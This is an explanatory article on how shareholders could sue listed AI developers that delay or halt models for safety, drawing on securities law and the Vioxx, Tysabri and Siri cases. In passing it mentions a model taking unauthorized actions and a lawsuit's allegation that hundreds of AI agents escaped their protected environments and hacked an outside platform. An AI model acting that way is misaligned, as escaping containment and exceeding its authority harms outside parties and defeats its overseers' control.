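# Shareholder lawsuits when a listed AI company delays or halts a product for safety

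## How shareholders can sue over a safety pause

When a listed company delays, restricts or withdraws a product because it turns out to be dangerous, the news may lower its share price, and shareholders who lost money may sue. Makers of medicines, cars and aircraft have faced such suits for decades. Leading AI companies have little experience of them, since several of the most prominent stayed private until 2026.

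An AI developer might train a new model, the system that underlies a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, and tell investors to expect it in the spring. If the model helps a tester plan an attack on a power grid during the last round of tests, or takes actions that nobody authorized, the company might hold it back. Its shares could then drop as rivals keep selling and analysts cut their revenue forecasts. A safety pause is any decision to delay, withhold, restrict, halt or withdraw a product for safety reasons. The threat of a lawsuit could discourage such pauses or protect them, depending on what shareholders can sue for and what they must prove.

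### Which developers have public shareholders

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have traded publicly for years, but each has large businesses besides AI models, so one delayed model is a small part of what their shareholders own. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI's business, went public in June 2026 and raised about $75 billion. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the shares closed their first day at $97.17, for a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion.

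At that valuation, a 10% fall would erase $175 billion. Founders, staff and early investors would bear most of the loss, because the shares sold in the offering make up only about 5% of the company. This matters in court because only some of the people who lose money in a fall can sue for fraud.

OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Fortune, 2026). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given events in AI safety, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. The company was still private on December 4 and planned to list sometime in 2027, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after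 GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. None of this shows that OpenAI fears shareholder suits. Financial concerns may have mattered as much as safety, since Forlini also reports that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

### Three routes to court

| | Securities class action | Derivative suit | Suit to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
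| Who sues | Investors who bought shares while a false statement held up the price | A current shareholder, on the company's behalf | Shareholders with a minimum stake |
| Whom they sue | The company and the executives who made the statement | Directors and officers | Directors |
| For what wrong | Misleading investors | Breach of the duties of care or loyalty | Failure to weigh profit against other interests |
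| Where | Federal court | Often the Delaware Court of Chancery, if the company is a Delaware one | Usually the Delaware Court of Chancery |
| Who gets the money | The investors, after lawyers' fees | The company | Usually the company, though an order to the board may be the real aim |

Shareholders can sue under federal securities law over misleading statements about a pause, but not over the decision to pause itself. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), where minority shareholders objected to a merger that paid them $150 a share for stock they valued at $772 or more. The company had disclosed the terms, and the Court held that unfairness without deception was not fraud under the federal rule. An investor who thinks a pause was foolish but cannot point to a misleading statement has to sue under state corporate law, where judges will review the directors'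 decision but usually defer to it.

### Securities class actions

Most of these cases rest on Rule 10b-5, an anti-fraud rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. One or a few investors sue for everyone who bought in the same period. They have to establish each of the following:

- A false or misleading statement. An executive said something untrue, or told half of the truth in a way that misled. Pure silence is not enough, as the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), so a company that has said nothing about its test results does not break this rule merely by keeping a bad one to itself.
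- Materiality. A reasonable investor would have thought the fact important. For something that may or may not happen, such as a launch slipping, courts weigh how likely it was against how much it would matter to the whole company. A modest chance of losing the flagship model can be material when the near-certain delay of a minor tool is not.
- Scienter. The speaker meant to deceive, or was seriously reckless about the truth. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes this hard to plead: the complaint must contain facts that make a guilty state of mind at least as plausible as an innocent one, and investors normally have to write it before they can demand internal documents.
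- Reliance. Investors bought because of the statement. Few of them will have read it, so since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) courts have presumed that the price in an efficient market reflects public statements and that buyers relied on the price. Without that presumption each investor would have to prove reliance separately, and a class action would rarely be workable.
- Loss causation. The price fell because the truth came out, and not for some other reason. Lawyers call the news that exposes the falsehood a corrective disclosure.
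- Loss. The investor actually lost money. The 1995 statute ties the maximum to the average share price over the 90 days after the corrective disclosure, so a price that recovers takes much of the claim with it.

Suppose that on March 1 the chief executive of an AI developer says its next model will go on sale in April. On March 20 a test shows that the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. On March 25 the finance chief tells a conference that testing has gone well and the model is still due in April. On April 2 the company announces an indefinite delay, and the shares fall from $100 to $85.

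A pension fund that bought on March 10 has lost $15 a share but has no good fraud claim, because the forecast was honest when the chief executive made it. A fund that bought on March 26 lost the same amount and has a plausible claim if the finance chief knew about the test, because it paid $100 for a share that would have cost about $85 if he had told the truth. But if the shares average $92 over the next 90 days, that fund can recover no more than $8 a share. An investor who bought a year earlier and held on also lost $15 a share but cannot sue under Rule 10b-5, which gives a private claim only to buyers and sellers.

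The law would also treat the finance chief's two remarks differently. "April still holds" is a forecast, and a federal rule protects many forecasts if they carry real warnings or if the speaker did not know they were false. "Testing has gone well" describes something that has already happened, so the rule does not protect it. If the company had announced the delay on March 21, the shares might have fallen just as far, but hardly anyone would have had a claim, because the legal exposure comes from the eight days between the conference and the announcement.

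A newly listed company also faces a stricter rule. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement, the document through which it offers its shares, even if nobody meant to deceive investors. Investors can bring that claim in state or federal court, and the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover statements made in an initial public offering. But the offering price limits the damages. Anthropic's shares were 45% above that price on December 4, according to Forlini, so they would have to fall by almost a third before a section 11 plaintiff could claim any loss.

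### Event-driven suits

A classic securities fraud case begins when a company admits that its past profits were wrong, whereas an event-driven suit begins when a bad event in the business, such as an explosion, a recall or a failed trial, brings down the share price. Plaintiffs' lawyers then search the company's earlier statements for one that the event makes look false, such as a promise that safety comes first or a warning that something "could" happen when it already had. A safety pause fits this pattern easily because the announcement gives plaintiffs a dated fall in the share price and an admission that something was wrong with the product.

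Critics complain that this turns every corporate misfortune into a fraud case. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine has a running joke that everything is securities fraud. Critics also point out that because the company or its insurer pays, current shareholders largely compensate earlier buyers, and investors in both groups partly compensate themselves.

The criticism is fair for suits based on slogans, but courts dismiss claims over statements too vague for anyone to rely on, which they call puffery. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court added that when the alleged falsehood is generic and the later bad news is specific, there is weaker evidence that the falsehood propped up the share price. The criticism is much less fair where executives knew of a danger and told the market there was none. Such a suit penalizes concealment of the danger, which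 is useful even if the event prompted the suit.

AI developers that publish long safety policies with tests and thresholds face a particular problem, because a specific promise is easier to prove false than a slogan. A developer that says it will not release a model above a certain risk level has warned investors that it may pause, which helps its defense if they sue over a pause. But if it releases such a model anyway, plaintiffs can use the statement as strong evidence against it.

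### Derivative suits and Delaware law

A shareholder who objects to the pause itself will nearly always have to bring a derivative suit, in which one shareholder sues on the company's behalf over a harm to the company. In a direct suit, shareholders sue over a harm to themselves, as when a board misleads them before a vote. Delaware judges distinguish the two by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. Revenue lost by holding a model back from sale is the company's loss, and it affects shareholders only through the value of their shares.

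A shareholder derivative suit is hard to bring because the claim belongs to the company. The plaintiff generally must have owned shares when the board made the decision and must keep them throughout the case. The board normally controls the company's claims, so the shareholder must either ask it to sue or convince the judge that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Any money goes to the company, so someone with a hundred shares gains almost nothing from winning. The lawyers, who can earn a fee from the recovery, often have more at stake than the client.

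Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and give the decision real attention, and they breach it only by gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for private advantage. Many large companies have an exculpation clause in their charters, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Judges also presume that informed and disinterested directors made a valid decision, a presumption called the business judgment rule.

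Directors will not normally owe damages for a hasty or overcautious pause. A plaintiff would need to show something like a director holding a stake in a rival that profited from the delay. Officers have slightly less protection, because Delaware does not allow a charter to exculpate them in derivative suits. That could matter at an AI developer, where the chief executive, rather than the board, may decide to hold back a model.

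Shareholders can also use the duty of loyalty to sue over a failure to pause. In an oversight claim, also called a *Caremark* claim, a shareholder accuses directors of failing in bad faith to set up or heed a system for monitoring the company's central risks. Directors who saw alarming test results, did nothing and let the release go ahead would be natural targets. Before filing either kind of claim, a shareholder can demand the company's books and records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law and may obtain the board's minutes. A board that recorded its reasons for stopping is then in a better position than one that decided by phone and left no record.

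American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a company's shareholders and its directors, wherever its offices are. Delaware law therefore governs these disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are incorporated in Delaware but have headquarters in San Francisco. SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Its listing terms direct shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, and prohibit investor class actions, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Attorneys told Law360 that investors would certainly challenge those terms, which are untested.

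### Suits to enforce a balancing duty

The remaining route exists only at a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. A shareholder could argue that the board gave too much weight to safety and too little to financial interests, or the reverse. Anthropic is the only PBC among the listed developers. OpenAI's business, which is not listed, is also a PBC.

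Customers, neighbors and the general public cannot enforce this duty, and neither can a small shareholder acting alone. At a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investment funds could meet that threshold at Anthropic. At an unlisted company, only the 2% threshold applies. OpenAI has been seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and 2% of that is $25 billion. Listing would therefore allow far more of OpenAI's investors to sue to enforce the duty.

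### Suits over stopping and over not stopping

So far, the legal pressure on AI companies has come mostly from people who think the companies should have stopped something. A derivative suit in California federal court accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The alleged harm is a large number of copyright and biometric privacy lawsuits rather than a dangerous model, but a shareholder could plead a board's failure to act on bad test results in much the same way.

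Four nonprofit groups that are not shareholders sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI units under California's unfair competition law on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their pleading, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens by alleging that in July hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover it. If the groups won, the pause would be compulsory, and a shareholder could hardly blame directors for obeying a court order.

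News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a shareholder suit over a safety pause at any of these AI developers, although reporters may not notice a complaint until some time after it is filed. The lack of reported suits is little evidence of how one would fare, because Anthropic had been publicly traded for just over two weeks by then and SpaceX for about six months.

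## Two medicines withdrawn for safety: Vioxx and Tysabri

Drug withdrawals are the closest precedents for an AI developer that stops selling a valuable model for safety reasons. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx on September 30, 2004, and its shares fell by about a quarter. Five months later, Biogen Idec and Elan suspended Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. Biogen's shares fell 42.5% in a day and Elan's American shares fell 70%. Investors sued all three companies for fraud. Merck and its insurers eventually paid more than $1 billion, while Biogen and Elan, whose shares had fallen much further, got their cases dismissed at the first stage.

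### What Merck said about heart attacks

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can harm the stomach. Vioxx worked differently and avoided this, and investors expected very large sales when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. Some Merck employees already feared that it might harm the heart. *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Richard Reynolds et al* (McMahon and Scott, 2010) traces the concern to internal emails from as early as 1996. In 1998 an in-house study suggested that Vioxx caused more cardiovascular problems than a placebo or another arthritis drug, and Merck did not publish the results for several years.

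A larger trial called VIGOR, which ended in March 2000, compared Vioxx with naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but, as the FDA later described it, four to five times as many heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck announced on March 27, 2000 that the naproxen patients had suffered fewer cardiovascular events, and suggested that naproxen had protected them. It cited no study to support that explanation.

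Merck had disclosed the worrying result, and the main dispute was over its explanation. Investors said that Merck kept assuring them Vioxx was safe for the heart when it had good reason to think otherwise. An AI developer could face the same problem if it publishes a bad test score along with a reassuring reason to ignore it.

In a public warning letter in September 2001, the FDA told Merck that the naproxen explanation was possible but unproven, and that Merck's promotion had left out the other reasonable explanation, that Vioxx itself made clotting more likely. Merck's shares fell 6.6% over a few days but had recovered by October 1. They hardly moved after October 9, when the *New York Times* quoted Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, as saying that either naproxen lowered the heart attack rate or Vioxx raised it.

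Investors filed the first securities suit on November 6, 2003, shortly after researchers at a Harvard-affiliated hospital linked Vioxx to a higher risk of heart attack. Merck withdrew the drug almost eleven months later, when a long-term trial on colon polyps also showed more cardiovascular events. The withdrawal therefore did not prompt that suit, but it greatly enlarged the losses that investors could claim.

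### The Supreme Court's ruling on time limits

Merck first argued that the investors had sued too late. They had to sue within two years of discovering "the facts constituting the violation" and within five years of the violation itself. Merck said the FDA's letter and the press coverage had made the dispute over Vioxx public by November 2001. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case in 2007. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reinstated it the next year because it found that nothing public by November 2001 gave investors reason to suspect that Merck disbelieved its own explanation.

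In April 2010 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the investors. The two-year filing period starts when investors discover the relevant facts, or when reasonably diligent investors would have. WilmerHale's *What Does Merck & Co. v. Reynolds Mean for the Future* (2010) stresses that those facts include scienter, the intent to deceive. The investors had argued that they could not suspect fraud until November 2004, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Merck emails, according to Cooley's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Merck Case Regarding Statute of Limitations*. The Court did not need to accept that date, because investors had too little evidence before November 6, 2001, two years before the first suit.

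Before the ruling, McMahon and Scott warned that a loss for Merck could make drug companies more vulnerable when they discuss product safety in good faith. That concern is only partly justified, because the ruling gives investors longer to sue but they still have to prove scienter. For an AI developer, the ruling means that public debate about whether a model is dangerous does not by itself start the time limit for suing over a claim that executives privately knew it was.

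### How the Merck case ended

Judge Stanley Chesler let most of the claims against Merck, Scolnick and a second Merck scientist go forward in 2011, and in 2015 he ruled that a jury should hear most of them. He found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the defendants had knowingly or recklessly deceived investors by saying that the data did not indicate a possible heart risk, according to BLB&G's *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities Litigation (Vioxx-Related)*, a case history by one of the investors' law firms. Merck could not defeat the claims by calling its reading of the data an opinion, according to *Merck Vioxx Securities Litigation* by Kessler Topaz, another of the investors' firms. Two months before the 2015 ruling, the Supreme Court had held in *Omnicare* that an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out known facts that undercut it.

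The judge also threw out the claims over statements that Merck made before it announced the VIGOR results, despite the earlier emails and the 1998 study. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey had already held in 2011 that investors could not sue over statements or omissions on or after the day of the withdrawal, because these were not material and had not caused the losses. This left for trial the statements from the four and a half years when Merck had the VIGOR results and was still selling the drug.

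Merck settled in January 2016, less than two months before trial. Investors received $830 million, and another $232 million went into a fund for legal fees and expenses, according to PR Newswire's *Co-Lead Counsel Announce a Proposed Settlement of Merck & Co., Inc. Vioxx* (2016). The court gave final approval that June. Merck admitted no wrongdoing and put its own cash payment at about $680 million after insurance, so its insurers must have covered roughly $380 million (Merck, 2016).

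Patients' lawsuits cost Merck far more than shareholders' suits did. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to people who said the drug had injured them, and in 2011 it paid another $950 million to settle government claims and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, according to The D&O Diary's *Merck Agrees to Settle Long-Running Vioxx-Related Securities Class Action Lawsuit* (2016). Judged by legal costs alone, continuing to sell the drug would have been a bigger risk to Merck than any shareholder suit over withdrawing it.

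### What Biogen and Elan knew about Tysabri

Tysabri keeps white blood cells out of the brain, where they attack nerve fibers in people with multiple sclerosis. The same effect could leave patients open to opportunistic infections, which a healthy immune system would fight off. The FDA granted accelerated approval on November 23, 2004, based on about a year of trial data, and required the companies to finish the trials.

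On February 7, 2005, a doctor in San Francisco admitted a patient from a Tysabri trial whose symptoms looked to him like progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and usually fatal brain infection. He told Biogen at once, according to the investors' complaint against Elan. Biogen's senior officers learned at a noon meeting on February 18 that two patients had the disease and that one of them had died. Biogen's chief executive later said that the company reported to the FDA the same day. Elan's chief executive, Kelly Martin, said that the two companies and the FDA decided to withdraw Tysabri four or five days later. The companies announced the withdrawal on February 28, and investors sued Biogen two days later.

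At the end of March the companies disclosed a third case, in a patient who had died in 2003 and whose illness doctors had mistaken for brain cancer. Elan's shares fell another 56%, bringing their total loss since the withdrawal to about 90%.

Executives at both companies had been very positive about Tysabri. Martin told analysts in May 2004 that it had "no side effect", and in January 2005 that trials of the drug alone in multiple sclerosis had shown no opportunistic infections. Biogen's executives spoke of its "blockbuster potential" and their "huge safety database". Some of these remarks look worse in hindsight than Merck's careful account of the naproxen result.

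### Why the courts dismissed the Tysabri suits

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the dismissal of the Biogen suit. In *New Jersey Carpenters Pension & Annuity Funds v. Biogen Idec Inc*, Chief Judge Lynch (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that the company's statements were misleading and asked whether the executives had known they were. The investors first alleged that Biogen knew of deaths from PML before February 18. They had no facts to support that, and then claimed instead that the company had known about other infections.

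Of about 3,900 patients who took Tysabri in the trials, eight (0.2%) developed opportunistic infections, and three of the eight had PML. The complaint did not specify when executives had learned of the other five cases, or why they should have concluded that the drug was responsible. Anonymous witnesses did not provide this information either. One, a data entry clerk, said that Biogen received 50 to 60 reports of medical problems a day, but could not show that the drug had caused them. The investors also complained that Biogen had promoted Tysabri for use alongside Avonex, its older multiple sclerosis drug. But the FDA had reviewed the first year of a trial that combined the two, and had found no great difference in safety.

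Share sales by executives made the case harder to dismiss. The investors alleged that insiders had made more than $137 million and that several had sold nearly all the shares they held at the start of the class period. Nearly all the sales came before the February 18 meeting, so they were not evidence that anyone had traded on news of the infection. The general counsel, Thomas Bucknum, sold after the meeting. He proposed a sale to his broker at 8:45 that morning, attended the meeting at noon and gave the order to sell at 1:30, for about $6 million. He later gave up $3 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission and agreed not to serve as an officer or director of a public company for five years. The sale troubled the judges, but Bucknum had made none of the disputed statements and no other defendant had sold after the meeting. The outcome could have been different if several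 executives had done so.

Biogen won without the law's protection for forecasts. The court refused to apply that protection even to statements that included sales projections, because the investors were challenging what the company knew about the drug's safety at the time.

### How quickly a company must announce the danger

Late in the case, the investors also argued that Biogen had misled at least those who bought shares in the ten days between the meeting and the announcement. Lynch called ten days reasonable, because Biogen had to find out whether Tysabri had caused the infections, whether the patients' medical histories could explain them, and whether the danger came from Tysabri alone or from combining it with Avonex. She thought an early announcement that proved wrong would have been irresponsible and might itself have broken securities law.

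In her view, Biogen had a duty to disclose the new facts within a reasonable time because it had already spoken about the drug's risks. The trial judge had suggested that it had no such duty, because it made no public statements during those ten days.

In New York, Judge Holwell (2008) also found that the company had used the time to investigate, in *In Re Elan Corp. Securities Litigation*. In his case, the period could have been as long as three weeks from the day the San Francisco doctor raised the alarm. Both judges quoted an earlier decision: "Managers cannot tell lies but are entitled to investigate for a reasonable time".

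Holwell dismissed the Elan suit on two grounds, though he let the investors ask permission to file a better complaint. On scienter, he found that nobody had diagnosed the brain infection in a Tysabri patient before February 2005, so the executives could not have been hiding it. The investors said Elan needed the drug to avoid bankruptcy and its executives wanted bigger bonuses, but nearly every company and executive has motives like these.

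His other ground is weaker today. Following an earlier ruling about the epilepsy drug Felbatol, he held that reports of infections were generally not material until they provided statistically significant evidence that the drug caused them. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected statistical significance as a requirement in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*. Holwell had declined to treat it as an absolute rule, and his finding on scienter does not depend on it. Still, an AI developer could not safely ignore alarming incidents just because there were too few for a statistical test.

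An earlier case that Holwell discussed may be a better guide. Bayer had received dozens of reports of muscle breakdown in people taking its cholesterol drug Baycol. The judge in that case ruled that Bayer's duty to disclose began in August 2000, when its drug safety executives agreed at a meeting that the dangers were "putting the brand at risk", although nobody had yet proved that Baycol was the cause. On that reasoning, an AI developer that has been telling investors its model is safe may have to correct itself soon after its senior safety staff agree that the model may be too dangerous to sell, even if the staff are still arguing about the evidence.

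### How far the comparison holds

These cases suggest that companies get into legal trouble for what they say before a withdrawal rather than for the withdrawal itself. But two drugs are a small sample, and other differences between the cases could have affected the results.

Merck defended its drug for years after VIGOR, which gave investors many statements to challenge, whereas Biogen announced the infections within ten days of learning about them. Merck's internal emails had also reached the press, and its investors eventually obtained documents and testimony, a stage the Tysabri investors never reached. The dismissals of the Tysabri suits mean that the investors could not plead a convincing case of fraud. They did not establish that the executives were honest, just as no jury found Merck liable to its investors.

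The cases were also in different courts, but Merck does not seem to have lost because the law in its court was more favorable to shareholders. In 2000 the Third Circuit, whose precedents bound the New Jersey judge, had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over the diet drug combination fen-phen, where 24 reports of heart valve damage suggested a link but did not establish one.

The best evidence comes from within the Merck case, where the same judge ruled on statements by the same company about the same drug. The judge allowed claims over statements from the period when Merck was selling Vioxx and already had the VIGOR results, and rejected claims over anything it said from the day of the withdrawal. The share-price falls support the same conclusion, because the companies with the larger falls won.

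Biogen won again in a later case over Tecfidera, another multiple sclerosis drug, after a patient taking it developed the same brain infection. The First Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2017 and noted that Biogen had repeatedly told investors the incident was hurting the drug's performance, according to *First Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities* (2017) by Skadden, which represented Biogen.

If a company has already misled its investors, however, withdrawing a product can serve as the corrective disclosure that gives them a loss to sue over. Merck's investors had a far more valuable claim after the company withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004 than before. A company with something to hide may therefore have a financial reason not to halt a product, even though halting one adds little risk of a fraud suit for an honest company.

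### From the fall in market value to damages

Investors cannot recover everything they lose when a product fails. In a fraud suit their damages depend on price inflation, the extra amount they paid per share because of the falsehood. A rough formula for the total is:

damages = inflation per share × shares that investors bought during the class period and still held when the truth came out

Suppose an imaginary company has one billion shares. In January its scientists find signs that its main product may be dangerous, but the chief executive tells investors that every test has been clean. In December the company confirms the danger and withdraws the product. The shares fall from $100 to $70, reducing the company's market value by $30 billion.

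Suppose an honest statement in January would have lowered the price by $12, because the danger was then only a possibility. Anyone who bought after the chief executive's remark therefore paid $12 too much. The other $18 of the fall reflects the later discovery that the danger was real, and the lost sales that followed. A buyer who knew the truth in January would still have borne that risk. In a real case, the two sides would hire economists to dispute this split, and the investors would try to claim much of the $18 as well, arguing that the hidden risk had come true.

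Suppose that long-term holders, who bought before January and never sold, own 700 million shares. They lose $21 billion and recover nothing. Investors who bought during the year and still hold their shares in December own the other 300 million. Their damages are $12 × 300 million, or $3.6 billion, which is 12% of the total loss. Someone who bought in March and sold in June recovers nothing if the inflation was $12 on both dates, because they passed the overcharge on to the next buyer.

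Had the chief executive told the truth in January, the damages would be zero, which is roughly how the courts saw Tysabri.

Settlements are usually much smaller than the damages investors claim. BLB&G puts the fall in Merck's market value after the withdrawal in the tens of billions of dollars. Even if the fall was only $20 billion, the $830 million that went to investors was about 4% of it.

### Why a company might keep hiding a danger

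The longer a company hides a known danger, the more people buy its shares at an inflated price, and the larger the class becomes. The table uses the same imaginary company and keeps the inflation at $12 a share, though in practice the inflation would often grow as the evidence of danger became stronger.

| Time before the truth comes out | Shares bought since the falsehood and still held | Damages |
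|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 million | $1.2 billion |
| 12 months | 300 million | $3.6 billion |
| 24 months | 450 million | $5.4 billion |

The table gives a company that has not yet misled anyone a good reason to be honest from the start. But once the chief executive has made the false statement, the incentives change. If the company corrects it after three months, it faces a claim for $1.2 billion. If it waits until month 12, the claim triples, but only if the truth comes out. The product may turn out to be safe, or nobody outside the company may ever see the test results. If executives put the chance of exposure below one in three, they can expect the company to pay less in damages by keeping quiet.

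Other features of the law make waiting more attractive. The five-year limit eventually ends claims over the oldest statements. The company and its insurers usually pay, so the executives who kept quiet may lose little themselves, and they may have left by the time investors find out.

Lawsuits by injured customers, however, give a company a strong reason not to hide a danger. While it hides the danger, it generally keeps selling the product, so more people get hurt and more of them can sue. Those claims cost Merck almost six times what its shareholders received. An AI company might have less reason to worry about such claims if victims could not easily trace their injuries to its model.

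## Two AI products delayed or halted: Apple's Siri and GM's robotaxis

Investors have already sued Apple and General Motors (GM) over AI products that were delayed or halted. Apple postponed a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, in March 2025 because the promised features did not yet meet its quality standards. Cruise, GM's self-driving unit, stopped its driverless taxis in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street and California suspended the company's permits. Both lawsuits concern statements that any AI developer might make about its next model, such as a launch date or a safety claim, although neither case involved a purely precautionary pause, in which a company holds back a working product before it hurts anyone.

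### What Apple said about Siri

Apple presented the new Siri at its developers' conference on June 10, 2024, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. The assistant was supposed to answer questions using personal information on the phone, such as messages and emails. Apple advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September and postponed it on March 7, 2025. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Apple then pulled the advertisements, which had been running for several months.

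A shareholder, Eric Tucker, sued in the Northern District of California on June 20, 2025 (case 25-05197). He accused Apple and its executives of misleading investors into believing that the features would launch on the iPhone 16, according to Law360's *Tucker v. Apple Inc. et al* (2025). A pension fund filed a second suit in July, adding claims about Apple's commissions on app sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Over App Sales Commissions, Siri AI Delay* (2025). South Korea's National Pension Service now leads the investors' case. On January 28, 2026, it filed a new, much longer complaint (case 25-06252) on behalf of everyone who bought Apple shares between May 3, 2024 and May 1, 2025.

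The Korean fund's main allegation, in Kessler Topaz's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), is that Apple "barely had a functional prototype" of the Siri it was promoting. The fund says Apple's AI staff admitted internally that they could not deliver what the company had described, while Apple told customers the technology was "Available now" to give them a reason to buy a new phone. *Apple, Inc*, by the fund's lawyers at Kessler Topaz, also alleges that Apple's demonstrations were video mock-ups of technology that did not exist. The lawyers rely partly on former employees' accounts and partly on a Better Business Bureau inquiry into Apple's advertising. No court has tested these allegations.

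### Apple's defense

Apple asked the court to dismiss the case on February 25, 2026. It said there was no proof that it knew, at the June 2024 conference, that two of the advanced Siri features would take longer than expected, according to Channel Africa's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. This argument about scienter may well succeed for the conference statements. But the fund also challenges statements from September and October 2024 and from an earnings call on January 30, 2025, five weeks before the delay. Even if Apple was honest at the conference, it could have known by the time of that call that the features were in trouble.

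Apple also disputes loss causation. Its lawyers called it a "massive and unsupported leap" to blame fraud for what they described as temporary price drops, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026).

The fund ties its Siri losses to four dates. On March 7 Apple announced the delay, and on March 12 Morgan Stanley published survey data suggesting the delay would slow iPhone upgrades. The *Wall Street Journal* published an article about Siri on April 3, and on May 1 Apple's executives gave investors no specific release date.

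Apple has a good argument about at least two of these. Morgan Stanley was mostly estimating how an announced delay would affect sales, not revealing that Apple had lied. The day before the May 1 fall, a federal judge had held Apple in contempt for violating an order about its App Store, so economists would have to estimate how much of the fall was related to Siri.

Both sides have finished their written arguments. No ruling on Apple's motion appears in news coverage up to early December 2026, so the court's main decision so far has been to appoint the Korean fund as lead plaintiff.

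Customers have done better than shareholders. People who bought iPhones sued Apple for false advertising, and Apple agreed to pay $250 million. Judge Noël Wise, who is also hearing the shareholder case, gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026, and eligible buyers could get up to $95 per device (Miller, 2026, *Apple’s $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here’s who gets paid*). California's consumer laws generally do not require buyers to prove that a company meant to deceive them. An AI developer that sells annual subscriptions by advertising a model it has not finished testing could therefore face its customers in court before a shareholder lawsuit makes much progress.

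### How the law protects forecasts

A product launch is a plan, and plans often go wrong for innocent reasons. Congress created the forward-looking statement protection in the 1995 securities litigation act so that investors could not sue merely because a forecast had failed. A judge has to answer roughly these questions:

1. Is the statement about the future? The statute covers financial projections, management's plans for products and services, and the assumptions behind them. "The new Siri will arrive with the iPhone 16" is a plan. "Available now" is not.
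2. Does the statute exclude it? Congress left out several kinds of statement, including those in an initial public offering.
3. Did the company identify it as a forecast and give meaningful warnings? The company has to name important things that could make this forecast wrong. On an earnings call, an executive can refer listeners to a written document that lists them.
4. If the warnings were inadequate, did the speaker actually know that the forecast was false? Recklessness is enough for a claim about a present fact, but not for one about a forecast. If the company is the defendant, an executive officer who made or approved the forecast must have known.

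A company can win on either of the last two questions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose precedents bind Judge Wise, held in *In re Cutera* (2010) that good warnings protect a forecast regardless of what the speaker knew. Taken literally, this would let an executive announce a launch date he knew was impossible, as long as the company gave good warnings about the risks.

Courts have made forecasts harder to protect by examining the warnings that accompany them. In *In re Quality Systems* (2017), executives of a health software company had combined growth forecasts with false assurances about current sales prospects. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect the forecasts because the company's warnings had not corrected those assurances. An AI developer would have the same problem if it warned that safety tests "could" delay a model that had already failed them.

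The rule tends to protect companies that merely miss a date. Tesla told investors in 2017 that preparations were "on track" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and fell far short. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021). It reasoned that announcing a schedule implies that it is achievable, so "on track" was part of the forecast and not a separate claim about the present.

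Apple's defense is therefore strongest on the launch date, if it gave adequate warnings, though the fund argues in its complaint that the protection does not apply. The fund has a stronger case over "Available now", and perhaps over the demonstrations. If viewers reasonably thought they were watching working software, Apple was making a claim about what it already had. Apple could answer that everyone at a developers' conference expects to see unfinished software.

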